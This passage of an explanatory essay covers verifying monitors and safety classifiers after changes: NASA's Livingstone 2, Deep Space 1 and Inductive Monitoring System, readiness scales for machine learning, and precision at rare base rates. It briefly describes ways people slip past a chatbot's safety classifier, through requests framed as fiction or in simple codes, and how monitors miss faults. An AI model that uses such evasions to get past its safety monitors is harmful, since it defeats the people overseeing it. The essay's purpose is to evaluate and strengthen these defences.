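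Keeping the model separate from the code takes deliberate work. In an earlier project, which simulated the propulsion system of NASA's X-34 rocket plane, the software that passed readings to the engine listed which readings each command would disturb and held them back until they had settled. Any change to the model could therefore require a change to the code. On Earth Observing 1, this would have meant re-uploading the whole software package, which took more than a week. The team instead moved this knowledge into the model by adding temporary modes, such as "opening" and "closing", during which the engine accepts any reading, so operators could update the model without changing the code.

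Even so, the problems in orbit arose where the engine met the satellite. In one long run the satellite sent images to the ground while recording new ones. Livingstone 2 saw the recorder's readings change without seeing the commands responsible, and raised a false alarm. At the end of a 55-day run an overloaded processor delayed the news of a command until after the telemetry showed its effect, which produced another. Hayden and colleagues found that the engine had reasoned correctly from what it received. (Their conclusion describes the 55-day run as free of false positives, and Malin and Oliver repeat the claim, but the detailed results record this alarm.)

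The processor also affected the diagnosis. In one scenario, Hayden and colleagues got a slightly different list of possible faults on the satellite than on the ground, because the limited computing power on board stopped the search early. Both lists were valid, but a line-by-line comparison test would have failed even though the engine and model were the same.

Malin and Oliver's claim therefore holds up for the engine's logic, since nobody traced an error in orbit to it. But a single verification is not enough for the engine's timing or the order in which data reach it. Both depend on the computer and the data source, so engineers should check them again when either changes.

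A verified engine does not make a new model easy to test. When seven new activities were added to the satellite's planning software, the team wanted to model them fully but made only minimal changes, because they feared expanding the model beyond what they could test.

### When retesting costs too much

Following the strict rule takes a lot of time, and the Deep Space 1 team could not always do it. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one test facility with real flight hardware. They ran most tests on cheaper computers with simulators, where they found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months.

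From January 1999, a board of senior project members voted on every proposed change, including bug fixes, down to the individual lines of code. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including 6 of the last 10. Each repair altered a system that had already been through several rounds of testing, and by then there was no time to repeat them. The board often preferred to fly with a known bug and arrange the experiment to avoid it.

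The team could not freeze the inputs, because in March the project decided that the software must not switch off the camera and could run the main engine for only about 12 hours. The team therefore compressed a six-day scenario into two days. The planner had relied on idle time between activities, and with less of it, the planner sometimes failed to find a plan within its time limit. Earlier tests had also assumed that the probe could always turn within 20 minutes, but some turns took over an hour. These problems, along with gaps in how the team generated tests, led to 22 change requests for the planner alone.

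In flight, the planner searched for its first plan in a way that the team had not seen on the ground. The engineers found that the probe's file of target asteroids differed from the copy on the test computer, but the planner handled the difference. The next day, the software failed to shut down the main engine because two of its processes were each waiting for the other. This race condition had never occurred in thousands of opportunities on the ground. The engineers soon had a patch, but the project refused to send it because it had not been tested enough. Instead, the project achieved the remaining goals by running a new six-hour scenario on the unpatched software.

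These faults were in the planning and execution software, not in Livingstone, but they still bear on the last two levels of the battery example. The race condition was in code that had passed its tests, and it was discovered only in flight. An engineer who skips verification at level 8 because the code is the same as at level 7 assumes that no such fault remains.

### A monitor that learns from telemetry

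Livingstone's engineers wrote its models by hand, whereas NASA's Inductive Monitoring System builds its own from archived telemetry. Among other uses, it monitors the four large gyroscopes that control the International Space Station's orientation. *General Purpose Data-Driven System Monitoring for Space Operations* (Iverson, Martin and colleagues, 2012) describes how the system works.

The system takes 13 numbers for each gyroscope every second, including vibration, bearing temperatures, rotation speed and electric current. It scales them to comparable ranges and treats them as one point in a 13-dimensional space. During training it processes 7 to 10 months of normal readings, one point at a time. If a point lies close enough to the centre of an existing cluster, the system stretches the box around that cluster to include it. Otherwise it starts a new box. The finished set of boxes, which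 Iverson and colleagues call a knowledge base, is the system's description of normal behaviour.

In operation, the program measures how far each new reading lies from the nearest box. Suppose there are only two dimensions, and the nearest box runs from 30 to 40 in scaled temperature and from 10 to 12 in scaled vibration. A reading of 43 and 16 is 3 units outside the box on the first axis and 4 on the second, so its straight-line distance from the box is 5. A reading inside any box scores zero. The program also reports how much each measurement contributed to the distance, which helps controllers find the cause.

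Engineers choose how close a point must be to join a cluster, how large a new box is, and how far a box stretches when it grows. The program handles points one at a time, so the same data in a different order can produce different boxes. To reproduce a knowledge base exactly, a team has to keep the data, their order and these settings.

The general version for the station's control room is the Anomaly Monitoring Inductive Software System. According to NASA, it passed Mission Control's acceptance testing at Johnson Space Center, and NASA also tested and certified 15 monitoring applications built on it. An earlier NASA notice lists four certified gyroscope applications and eleven for the station's cooling system that were still being certified. The applications apply the same method to different equipment, with knowledge bases built from that equipment's data. Mission Control thus approved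 the general program and then each use of it, as Malin and Oliver recommend.

Neither notice gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate, so the certification shows that the software met Mission Control's acceptance criteria but not how many faults it would catch. NASA mentions only one encouraging case, which engineers found in hindsight. The software detected signs of wear in archived data recorded several months before a backup rate gyro was removed from operation.

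### Updating the learned model

The cooling-system monitors received certification in June 2009. Iverson and colleagues write that engineers have regularly updated the knowledge bases since installation because the station gained new modules, a larger crew and experiments that needed more cooling. The account does not mention a new certification for each update. Retraining is easy, and for a similar monitor on the equipment that fuelled the Space Shuttle, Iverson and colleagues describe it as little more than extracting the new data and rerunning the training program.

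With this method, if engineers add new readings to existing boxes and leave the scales and the alarm threshold alone, the boxes can only grow or multiply. A reading that scored zero before will still score zero, and no reading can end up further from normal than it was. Earlier evidence about false alarms therefore still holds, but detection must be tested again because a fault that used to lie outside every box may now lie inside one. If engineers retrain from scratch, they lose the guarantee that no reading will end up further from normal.

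Retraining the monitor on new data is most dangerous when equipment wears slowly. The monitor treats all its training data as normal and scores every training point zero, including any faulty ones. Suppose a pump's bearing deteriorates over two years and the team updates the monitor every three months with the latest telemetry. After each update, the monitor accepts a slightly worse bearing as normal, so it may never raise an alarm.

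A team can guard against this by keeping recordings of known faults and replaying them after every update. The Shuttle fuelling team used recordings of hydrogen leaks from two earlier missions to test and tune the monitor before deployment.

Changes to the data source can disrupt a monitor more than changes to the equipment. In 2011 NASA engineers trained a monitor on a prototype space habitat in Texas, intending to check whether the habitat had survived its move to the Arizona desert. The data system's configuration changed between the two sites, which made the Texas baseline useless for comparison. The engineers retrained the monitor in Arizona, and on its first day there it detected a network failure that the operators had missed, but it could no longer be used to detect damage from the move. Data from similar equipment are also an imperfect substitute. The monitor for the Ares I-X test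 rocket learned from Shuttle data, and its alarms reflected differences between the vehicles rather than faults.

Losing one sensor is easier to handle. Iverson and colleagues delete that sensor's limits from every box and measure distance in the remaining dimensions. This can only shorten the distance, so the monitor may miss more faults but should not raise more false alarms. Engineers again know which evidence has weakened, in this case the evidence that the monitor detects faults.

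### Where a neural classifier fits

Roychoudhury and colleagues classify neural networks, like the battery equations, as domain-specific entities. Developers can divide the chatbot's classifier in the same way. Its core algorithm is the sequence of multiplications and additions that turns a text into a score. The implementation is the code and the chips that run it. The model consists of the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the rules for splitting text into pieces. The data source is users' requests.

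The division is much less useful for a classifier than for a battery. Engineers can check ComputeRUL's core algorithm with any battery, for example by testing whether it calculates the time to the limit correctly. The classifier's core arithmetic isn't specific to its task, and with other weights it could sort film reviews. A developer can verify that arithmetic once and reuse it, as Malin and Oliver propose, but this covers almost nothing that matters for safety.

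The training data also have no entry of their own. When a battery's sensor changes, the equations that model the battery stay the same until an engineer edits them. A classifier uses data first as the examples that set its weights and later as the requests it has to classify. To trace a change in its behaviour, developers need a fifth entry for the training data and procedure. Even the Inductive Monitoring System, which is far simpler than a neural network, needs this entry because the order of its training data affects the result.

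The effects of a change are also much harder to confine in a neural network. An engineer who adds a mode to the camera cover in Livingstone's model can follow the connections and list the other components it might affect. In the Inductive Monitoring System, comparing the boxes before and after an update shows which ones moved. Retraining a neural network on examples about one subject normally shifts weights it also uses for other subjects. Nobody can tell from the new weights which requests will now get a different answer, so the developers have to test subjects they never meant to change.

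Roychoudhury and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty, writing that algorithms that learn and use chance create more possible tests than anyone could run. Their division is still useful for listing what has changed, and their strict rule works better than the looser one. If the weights change, developers should treat every earlier measurement of the classifier's behaviour as out of date.

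### A chatbot classifier after two changes

The classifier in the earlier example catches 90 of 100 dangerous test requests and wrongly flags 50 of 10,000 harmless ones. Its developers discover that people get past it by presenting their requests as fiction. They add 5,000 examples of this trick to the training data and retrain the same network on the same hardware.

A retrained classifier can catch more dangerous requests overall and still miss some that the old version caught. If the old version caught 90 of 100 dangerous requests and the new one catches 94, the new one may have gained seven and lost three. If those three concern the same poison, retraining has opened a gap that doesn't show in the total. The developers can find it by comparing the two versions request by request.

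Suppose the new version catches 94 dangerous requests where the old version caught 90, but also flags 80 harmless requests where the old version flagged 50. The scores have shifted, so the old threshold no longer has the same effect. If the developers raise the threshold until the new version flags only 50 harmless requests, it might catch 91 dangerous ones. In a fair comparison, the gain is then one request instead of four.

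Some of the earlier evidence still applies. Tests of speed and of the connection to the chatbot should remain valid because the network has the same size and format. The written policy on what counts as dangerous also remains valid, as do the test requests, provided none of them are in the new training data. Findings from attacks on the old version or from monitoring it in service are now only a guide to what to test.

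Developers can recover part of the service record by running the new version on stored requests and having people review the cases where the old and new versions disagree. This gives a good idea of new false alarms. It is less informative about misses, because the people who wrote the stored requests were not trying to defeat the new version.

Suppose the developers place this classifier, unchanged, in front of a new, more capable language model. If the classifier reads only the user's request, it will give every stored request the same score as before. Its measured rates remain correct for those requests and their labels, but several assumptions behind those rates may no longer hold.

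When the model changes, the developers have to check the policy again. A question about making a toxin may be harmless in practice if the old model can only give a vague answer, but dangerous if the new one gives working instructions. If the policy changes, so do some of the labels on the test requests, and the developers have to recalculate the detection rate even though the classifier's scores are the same. The new model may also be able to decode requests that the old one could not, such as text in a simple code. The classifier may always have let these requests through, which did no harm while the model could not decode them.

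The evidence about the whole safety layer also no longer holds when the model changes, because the old model refused some dangerous requests itself. Suppose the classifier missed 10 of 100 dangerous requests and the old model refused 8 of those, so 2 received an answer. If the new model refuses only 5 of the same 10, then 5 receive an answer, which is two and a half times as many with the same classifier.

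| Evidence | After retraining | After the move to a new language model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and connection tests | Stand if size and format are the same | Connection tests lapse |
| Policy on dangerous requests | Stands | Needs review |
| Labels on test requests | Stand | Lapse wherever the policy changes |
| Detection and false-positive rates | Lapse | Stand for the old requests and labels only |
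| Alarm threshold | Lapses | Needs review, since a miss may now do more harm |
| Attacks on the classifier alone | Lapse | Stand for the attacks already tried |
| Attacks on the whole safety layer | Lapse | Lapse |
| Record in service | Lapses | Lapses for the layer as a whole |

The right-hand column assumes a classifier that reads text. Some monitors instead read the language model's internal activations. A new model produces different activations, so developers have to train and test such a monitor again from the beginning, as with the habitat's Texas baseline.

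A developer in a hurry might retrain the classifier and replace the language model in the same release. If harmful answers then increase, nobody knows which change is to blame, a problem the battery example at level 6 illustrates. It is better to test the retrained classifier with the old language model first. This adds little time, because a computer can run thousands of stored requests overnight, whereas the Deep Space 1 team could manage only ten tests in four weeks on its flight hardware. Skilled attackers and human reviewers are much scarcer than computer time, so a developer who retrains every week can't give them a month with each version. When a repair is urgent, that developer faces a choice like the Deep Space 1 board's, between a tested classifier with a known gap and a repaired one that few people have tried to break.

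## Readiness scales written for machine learning

NASA's scale has no rule for a classifier whose developers retrain it every week and no entry for training data. Since about 2019, several groups have written readiness scales for machine learning to fill such gaps. These scales measure different things, so the same monitor can rank high on one scale and low on another.

### Why the original levels transfer poorly

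In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, a paper on military AI, Browne and Bailey (2025) argue that a model can reach level 7, where a prototype is demonstrated in the operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They write that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, whereas a model's failures depend on context. A program that recognises targets well in clear weather may fail in fog, and one field demonstration on a clear day would not show it. They add that the original levels don't explicitly cover data quality, model transparency or user trust.

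NASA's definition of a relevant environment already puts fog in the test, which answers the fog example. The critics' stronger argument is that the limits of a learned component are hard to anticipate, so nobody can list every condition the test should include. A new scale can't provide that list either, but it can require developers to describe their data and look for gaps.

Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, also object that the original scale assumes deterministic technology, while learned systems are partly random. This matters less for most monitors, because a trained classifier usually gives the same score to the same input, although retraining it reintroduces randomness.

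### Reviews, cards and planned returns

The most detailed replacement is Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL), which Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) describe in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*. MLTRL has ten levels, and a project must pass a review to leave each one.

| Level | Stage | Data | What the reviewers check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First principles | None required | Soundness of the mathematics and ideas |
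| 1 | Goal-oriented research | A small sample, real or synthetic | Scientific rigour of early experiments |
| 2 | Proof of principle | Public benchmarks or simulations | Whether reproducible results support the research claims |
| 3 | System development | Much as at level 2, with subsets set aside for tests | Software practices, interfaces and version control |
| 4 | Proof of concept | Real data that represent the intended use | Practical usefulness, data quality, privacy and security |
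| 5 | Capability | As at level 4, with pipelines that more people can use | Completion of all research-stage tests, and draft product requirements |
| 6 | Application development | Adversarial examples, altered inputs and data from other sources | Code quality, product requirements and legal compliance |
| 7 | Integration | A fixed "golden" dataset and critical scenarios | Data pipelines and test suites |
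| 8 | Flight-ready | Live data in shadow mode | Every requirement and its validation, before a decision to deploy |
| 9 | Deployment | Live data, with checks for drift | At regular intervals, whether any part should return to an earlier level |

The head of the research team reviews level 0 alone, engineers from outside the team join at level 3, and by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. Each requirement has a risk score, which is the probability of failure multiplied by the component's value, rated from 1 to 10. For a monitor of rare faults, the probability of a missed fault is the figure the team is least likely to know.

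A document called a TRL Card accompanies the technology from level to level. Lavin and colleagues include one for a program that examines images of brain tissue. It records level 4 and an accuracy above 97% on the five main types of brain cancer. According to the card, changing the imaging source means retraining the full model, and the result assumes images from exactly the same sensors, so a hospital with a different scanner can tell that the 97% doesn't apply to it.

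MLTRL also allows technology to move down the scale, in what Lavin and colleagues call switchbacks. A team may discover a technical gap during integration and return one component to research. Reviewers may also send a component back, often because priorities or funds have changed. Other returns are built into the process, such as a path from level 9 to level 4. In each case the component loses its level and has to pass the intervening reviews again. When a promising training method for a NASA meteor detector wasn't finished at level 8, the team returned the method to level 7 for the next version and released the rest of the system.

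Any change to a deployed component sends it back to level 7 or earlier. "Or earlier" matters for the chatbot's retrained classifier because level 7 has integration tests and the golden dataset, but the adversarial examples belong to level 6. A team that returned only to level 7 could release new weights without retesting on the adversarial examples, which are the most relevant to people who disguise their requests.

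The evidence that MLTRL works is its developers' accounts of five projects. Lavin and colleagues often write that a project would have missed a problem without the framework, but they report no comparable project that didn't use it. The accounts show that teams can use the process on different kinds of problems, but not whether it produces more reliable systems than ordinary good practice.

### Readiness at a fixed breadth of task

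The European Commission's AI Watch initiative kept NASA's nine levels and added a second axis for generality, meaning how broad a task the technology has to handle. Vasquez and colleagues report that in the resulting charts, published in 2020, only narrow applications reach the highest levels. A statement of readiness therefore has no clear meaning unless it specifies how broad the task is.

The same learning method might be at level 9 for monitoring one gyroscope model on one spacecraft, but only at level 3 for monitoring any rotating machine. A buyer who sees only the 9 may assume that it covers the broader task.

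The charts make this mistake visible, but breadth is hard to put on one axis. A chatbot classifier can handle many languages and few kinds of danger, or the reverse, and it isn't obvious which is more general. Developers can also narrow a claim about a classifier more easily than they can narrow its inputs. A classifier rated at a high readiness level for plain English requests will still receive requests in other languages and in code.

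### Minimum thresholds

Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024), in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*, modified NASA's scale for national security and called the result the AI Readiness Level. A system has to meet a minimum standard on each of five criteria, which Browne and Bailey later explained at greater length:

- Alignment means that the system's behaviour stays within the goals, laws and ethical limits that its commanders set.
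- Justified confidence means that tests across many conditions, including attempts to break the system, give good reason to trust it.
- Governance covers accountability, version control, monitoring and a way to shut the system down.
- Data readiness means that the training and test data are good enough and varied enough for the task, and that new data will keep arriving.
- Human readiness means that operators have the training, procedures and displays to use the system well.

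Strength on one criterion can't compensate for weakness on another. A monitor with an excellent test record would still fail if its operators didn't know what to do with an alarm.

According to Vasquez and colleagues, the case studies for this framework include systems at TRL 9 that drop to level 1 once an assessor considers the AI-specific risks. But Browne and colleagues describe their cases as hypothetical, so the drop illustrates the rules and is not evidence of how many real products would fail.

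The thresholds are also loose. Browne and Bailey say a 5% error rate may or may not be tolerable, depending on whether the system controls a weapon or only makes recommendations. That is sensible, but it leaves the assessor to choose the number. They concede that alignment is partly a normative judgement, that governance can turn into box-checking and that human readiness can be subjective. They would also allow deployment of an urgently needed system that only partly meets one criterion, provided that someone records the shortfall and plans around it.

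*Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) takes the governance criterion further, arguing that TRLs rate the technology but leave out institutional factors such as data-sharing agreements and human oversight. It proposes assessing whether an institution is prepared to deploy a particular AI system at a particular scope. A hospital could then be ready to use a monitor on one ward but not throughout the building.

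### Human readiness

Human factors specialists have a separate nine-level scale, the Human Readiness Levels, for assessing whether a technology is ready for the people who use it. The scale became a US standard in 2021. Levels 1 to 3 cover research into what users need and can do. At levels 4 to 6, testing progresses from single tasks to a realistic simulation. Representative users test the design in the operational environment at level 7 and with the completed system at level 8. Level 9 requires successful use in operations and continued checks on how people and the system perform together.

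*Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) gives each human readiness level a technical exit criterion and a social one. The paper's example is a model that ranks maintenance jobs by reading failure records. At level 1, the team identifies the records the model will need and studies how engineers and managers interpret them. At level 3, it selects candidate models and decides how alerts will reach staff. At level 4, it trains and tunes the model, and maintenance workers try parts of the job with a prototype.

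This approach suits monitors whose alarms go to people, because it schedules the first trial with users long before the monitor is finished. If controllers ignore the gyroscope alarm because it looks like a routine message, the team finds out while the display is still easy to change. But combining two criteria makes the score harder to interpret. The original human scale complements a TRL, so a project can report technology at 7 and people at 3. Once model training counts towards the human level, a low score may reflect a problem with the model or with the people.

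### A scale scored by language models

Vasquez and colleagues combined MLTRL, the AI Watch levels and a 2019 set of data-readiness dimensions into the Unified AI Readiness Level, which differs from Browne and colleagues' similarly named scale. An assessor can apply the unified scale to a written description of a project without seeing the team's internal records.

The assessor begins with an evidence ladder, which sets the level according to the most realistic environment in which the technology has been demonstrated. Results on public benchmarks qualify for level 3, tests on real, representative data in a relevant environment for level 5, and a pilot or shadow deployment for level 7. Level 9 requires sustained operation with drift checks and a retraining process. Plans don't count as evidence, and a project that uses a pretrained model doesn't inherit that model's level.

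Six dimensions can then cap the level: the specification of the task, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge, and the choice and tuning of the algorithm. An admitted deficiency caps the project at 6 or 4, depending on its severity. A regulated application without certification can't exceed 7. The rule is

final level = min(ℓ, c₁, …, c₆, ρ, v)

where ℓ is the ladder level, the c's are the six caps, ρ is the regulatory cap and v is a final reviewer's opinion. If a pilot earns 7 but the legality of its data is unresolved, the result is 4.

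The RAIL program applies this rule with a panel of language models. One model instance places the project on the readiness scale, and six others each look for gaps in one dimension without access to the others' answers. Ordinary code then takes the minimum. A "chief expert", also a language model, can lower the result but not raise it.

Vasquez and colleagues tested the panel on ten graduate theses from one Mexican institution and compared it with a single model instance that applied each rulebook in one pass.

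| Rulebook and assessor | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRL, single model | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| AI Watch levels, single model | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| Unified scale, single model | 4.7 | 3–5 |
| Unified scale, panel | 4.5 | 3–5 |

Using the AI Watch rulebook, the single model placed six theses at level 7, including one that had reconstructed only one object with a real camera. The model identified this limitation but still assigned level 7. When both used the unified scale, the panel and the single model differed on only two theses. In one, on detecting tomatoes, the panel's data-quality expert found a sentence stating that the validation images were unevenly divided between classes, and lowered the level from 5 to 4.

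Finding that sentence is an advantage for narrow, separate questions. The rest of the evidence is thin. The theses had no expert-assigned levels, so Vasquez and colleagues could measure agreement but not accuracy. They also ran only one language model with one random seed. The chief expert never lowered a result, so the test gives no evidence that this stage helps. The panel took about 131 seconds per thesis, compared with 22 for the single model.

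The way the method handles missing information is a more serious problem for safety work. A panel member may cap the score only if the description mentions a gap, and an unreadable answer counts as no cap. Vasquez and colleagues chose this to stop models from inventing deficiencies. It works for sorting theses, but a developer could raise a monitor's score by deleting a sentence that discloses poor data. An assessor deciding whether to rely on a monitor should treat missing evidence about data as a gap.

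### Combining the parts of a system

MLTRL and the unified scale both give a system the level of its lowest essential part, as NASA does. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (2026) proposes nine levels for the written instructions that developers give to language models. It uses gating thresholds for a similar purpose, to prevent high scores elsewhere from hiding a weakness.

The minimum can still miss a weakness between parts. A monitor and a switching program may each work perfectly on their own while the switching program misreads the monitor's alarm. Livingstone 2's false alarms in orbit arose at a connection between parts. *Integration Readiness Levels* (National Academies, 2024) reports that one workshop speaker doubted that the US defence department appreciated how complex it is to integrate separately developed components.

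Integration Readiness Levels rate each connection between two technologies from 1 to 9. *Defining an Integration Readiness Level for Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Forbes and colleagues, 2009) defines the levels. At level 3, the two technologies can exchange data that both can interpret. Level 4 adds a check that the data received are the data sent. At level 7, the connection meets its requirements for performance and reliability, and at level 9 it has worked in real missions. Sauser and colleagues write that many failed integrations never get past level 3, because engineers assume that exchanging data successfully is enough.

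In Brian Sauser's original version of the System Readiness Level, engineers multiply a matrix of integration levels by the list of TRLs and average the results. Ross (2016), in *Application of System and Integration Readiness Levels to Department of Defense Research*, objects that the resulting number, between 0 and 1, has no clear meaning and gives component developers no guidance. He also cites Kujawski's complaint that a mature component can hide an immature one.

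Ross's revision calculates a score for each component:

component score = TRL × average integration score × manufacturing score

He divides each integration and manufacturing level by the level he expects at the project's current funding stage, so a component on schedule keeps its TRL. The system's score is the average over all components.

Suppose a gyroscope safety layer has three components at the final stage, where Ross expects integration level 9. The monitor is at TRL 7, and the telemetry link and switching software are at TRL 9. Every connection is at 9 except the one between the monitor and the switching software, which is at 3. If manufacturing is complete, the calculation is:

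| Component | TRL | Average integration score | Component score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 7 | (9/9 + 3/9) ÷ 2 = 0.67 | 4.7 |
| Telemetry link | 9 | (9/9 + 9/9) ÷ 2 = 1 | 9 |
| Switching software | 9 | (9/9 + 3/9) ÷ 2 = 0.67 | 6 |

The system scores 6.6, well below the average TRL of 8.3, and managers can see from the gap that they should look at the connections. The minimum TRL is 7, which doesn't point to the connections. But if the team includes connections in the minimum, it falls to 3, which identifies the weak connection directly.

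Averaging also brings back the masking that Kujawski complained about, in which high scores hide a low one. If every connection were at 9 and the monitor at TRL 3, the system would score (3 + 9 + 9) ÷ 3 = 7. Ross says his method reduces this masking, and he proposes limiting the integration and manufacturing scores to 1 as an extra safeguard, but the average can hide an immature monitor even with that limit. Without the limit, the cooling subsystem in his own laser example has a TRL of 3 and a score of 3.29, although he wants no score to exceed the TRL.

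The minimum is the better rule for a safety layer in which every part has to work, but it shouldn't be read as a performance estimate. If a monitor detects 90% of faults, the link delivers 95% of alarms and controllers respond correctly to 80% of those delivered, and these failures are independent, the layer handles about 68% of faults, which is lower than the 80% rate of its weakest part.

### One monitor on three scales

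Suppose a team has trained a gyroscope monitor for one spacecraft and run it on live telemetry for six months, with its alarms hidden from the controllers. The monitor produced about as many false alarms as the team predicted. The team has passed the MLTRL reviews up to level 5, but the code is still a prototype. In its report, the team acknowledges that the test recordings contain only three real faults among thousands of fault-free hours, and that it has done nothing about the imbalance. The project has an owner, version records and a procedure for switching the monitor off, but no controller has practised with the alarms.

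On NASA's original scale, the team could make a reasonable case for level 7. The three newer scales give different answers.

| Scale | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| MLTRL | Level 5 | The team hasn't done the engineering and robustness tests of level 6 |
| Browne and Bailey's five criteria | Not ready to deploy | Justified confidence, data readiness and human readiness fall short |
| Unified scale | Level 4 | The admitted imbalance caps a ladder level of 7 |

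Running in shadow mode is a level 8 activity in MLTRL, but a project can't skip the earlier levels. On the unified scale, the live run earns level 7 before the data-quality cap applies, as it did for the tomato thesis. Of the three sets of criteria, only Browne and Bailey's give a result that depends on the controllers' lack of practice.

The results differ because MLTRL records which engineering steps the team has completed, the unified scale takes into account both the most realistic test and any admitted gaps, and the five criteria concern readiness for use by real operators. The team could therefore improve its results without making the monitor detect more faults. Rewriting the code would help it pass MLTRL's level 6, training the controllers would help it meet the human readiness criterion, and deleting the sentence about imbalance would raise the unified level from 4 to 7.

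### Can the numbers be trusted?

Readiness levels are ordinal, so they give an order but not the distance between steps. Level 8 is not twice as ready as level 4, and multiplying or averaging levels can give arbitrary results. Suppose system A has two components at level 5, and system B has one at level 2 and one at level 9. B has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. If level 5 is relabelled as 6, and the levels above it are adjusted to keep the same order with 9 still at the top, A has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. A has the higher minimum under both labellings.

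Ross accepts that a single number loses information and can mislead, and he uses his score mainly to find components that lag behind. That is a fair use, but the individual technology and integration levels already show which components lag. Taking the minimum across different scales also requires assumptions, because someone has to decide, for example, that poor data quality is equivalent to level 4.

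Assessors also disagree. Vasquez and colleagues report a 2025 test in which a language-model assistant and human experts rated eight prototypes. They agreed exactly on four, differed by one level on three and by more than one on the last. A one-level error can matter a lot because NASA's threshold for a preliminary design review is a single level. In the thesis experiment, replacing the original rulebook with the AI Watch version raised the same model's average by 1.5 levels.

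Supporters of the newer scales reply that explicit criteria and mixed panels should reduce disagreement. That is plausible, but a convincing test would give the same project files to several independent panels and compare the levels they assign. Vasquez and colleagues leave a study of agreement between assessors to future work. Their own panel can't test the claim because its members are all copies of one language model and may share the same mistakes.

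Developers may also inflate their own scores. NASA's technologists overestimated their own projects' readiness, and a company selling a monitor has a stronger motive to do so. MLTRL adds reviewers from other teams, but many of them may still work for the organisation that wants to release the product. Certification by an independent test organisation, which Browne and Bailey suggest as one sign of good governance, addresses this motive more directly. Requiring demonstrated evidence, as the unified scale does, also helps if the assessor can see more than the developer's summary.

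The evidence for these scales is weakest on whether a higher level predicts success. To show that it does, researchers would need to assign levels before deployment, follow the systems in service and check whether those with higher levels failed less often. The published support is of other kinds. Sauser and colleagues surveyed 33 experts about which integration criteria were critical, and they describe an earlier analysis of projects such as the Mars Climate Orbiter and Ariane 5, in which analysts used integration levels to identify the weak areas. The analysts already knew what had gone wrong in those projects, so this was a much easier test than predicting a failure.

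Lavin and colleagues reasonably reply that MLTRL resembles a pilot's checklist, not an autopilot. A checklist can be useful even if the number of ticked boxes doesn't predict a crash. But a manager who accepts this defence shouldn't switch a monitor on just because it has reached a given level.

### The missing criteria for monitors

None of these scales has criteria specific to monitors; the closest material is in their general requirements and examples. Browne and Bailey include false-positive and false-negative rates under justified confidence but set no values for them. Lavin and colleagues discuss an anomaly detector for factory inspection, where real defects are rare and the balance between false alarms and misses shifted between sites. The team added calibration of that balance to its automated tests in response, but MLTRL doesn't require this for other detectors.

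A scale for monitors would need to require a detection rate at a stated false-positive rate, along with the number of real unsafe cases used to measure it. It would also need to cover how early the alarm comes, what happens if the monitor stops working, and whether it tends to fail on the same inputs as the system it monitors. A team using MLTRL can include all of this in its requirements at level 2, and the level 8 reviewers will then check it. If the team leaves it out, the monitor can pass every review without anyone asking how many faults it misses.

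## Measuring what a monitor adds to safety

A monitor with a high detection rate may still add little to safety if its genuine alarms are lost among false ones or come too late to act on. To judge its value, engineers have to combine its error rates with facts about the setting, such as how often unsafe cases occur and what happens after an alarm.

### Choosing a threshold

The chatbot's classifier from the earlier example has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% at one threshold, and rates of 96% and 3% at a lower one. If developers plot the two rates for every threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis, they get a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold only moves the classifier along its curve, so developers need a better classifier to reduce misses and false alarms together.

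Researchers often reduce the ROC curve to a single number, the area under it. This equals the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen unsafe case a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The area is useful for comparing monitors before choosing a threshold, but most of it lies at false-positive rates that no operator would accept.

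Suppose monitor A catches 60% of unsafe cases at a 1% false-positive rate, while monitor B catches 10% at that rate and 90% at a 20% false-positive rate. If straight lines join these points to the endpoints of each ROC curve, the area under the curve is about 0.80 for A and 0.86 for B. A developer who chose by area would pick B, although A catches six times as many unsafe cases at the 1% rate.

Overall accuracy can hide poor detection at low false-positive rates. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compares safety classifiers that answer at once with ones that write out their reasoning first. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at a 1% false-positive rate, one fine-tuned classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

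### When unsafe cases are rare

Suppose a chatbot receives one million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

Of roughly 5,095 flags, 95 are correct, which is under 2%. Catching all 100 harmful requests would barely raise that share, because 100 correct flags out of 5,100 is still under 2%. Most flags are false alarms because there are 9,999 safe requests for every harmful one.

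The share of flags that are right is the classifier's precision. If π is the base rate, s the detection rate and q the false-positive rate, then

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q)

For at least half the flags to be right, the ratio s/q has to be at least (1 − π)/π. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violence, shows that this bound holds for any classifier, including human judgement. The minimum ratio is 99 at a base rate of 1% and 9,999 at the chatbot's base rate of 0.01%, but the classifier's ratio is 190. To reach 9,999 with the same detection rate, the developers would have to cut false positives to fewer than one in 10,000 safe requests.

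A test set with equal numbers of harmful and safe requests hides the problem completely. The same classifier has these precisions at different base rates:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 95.5% |
| 5% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 65.7% |
| 0.01% | 1.9% |

*SITO* (2026), which tests a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, reports precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. This is good practice, but evaluating a monitor for very rare dangers requires much lower assumed rates.

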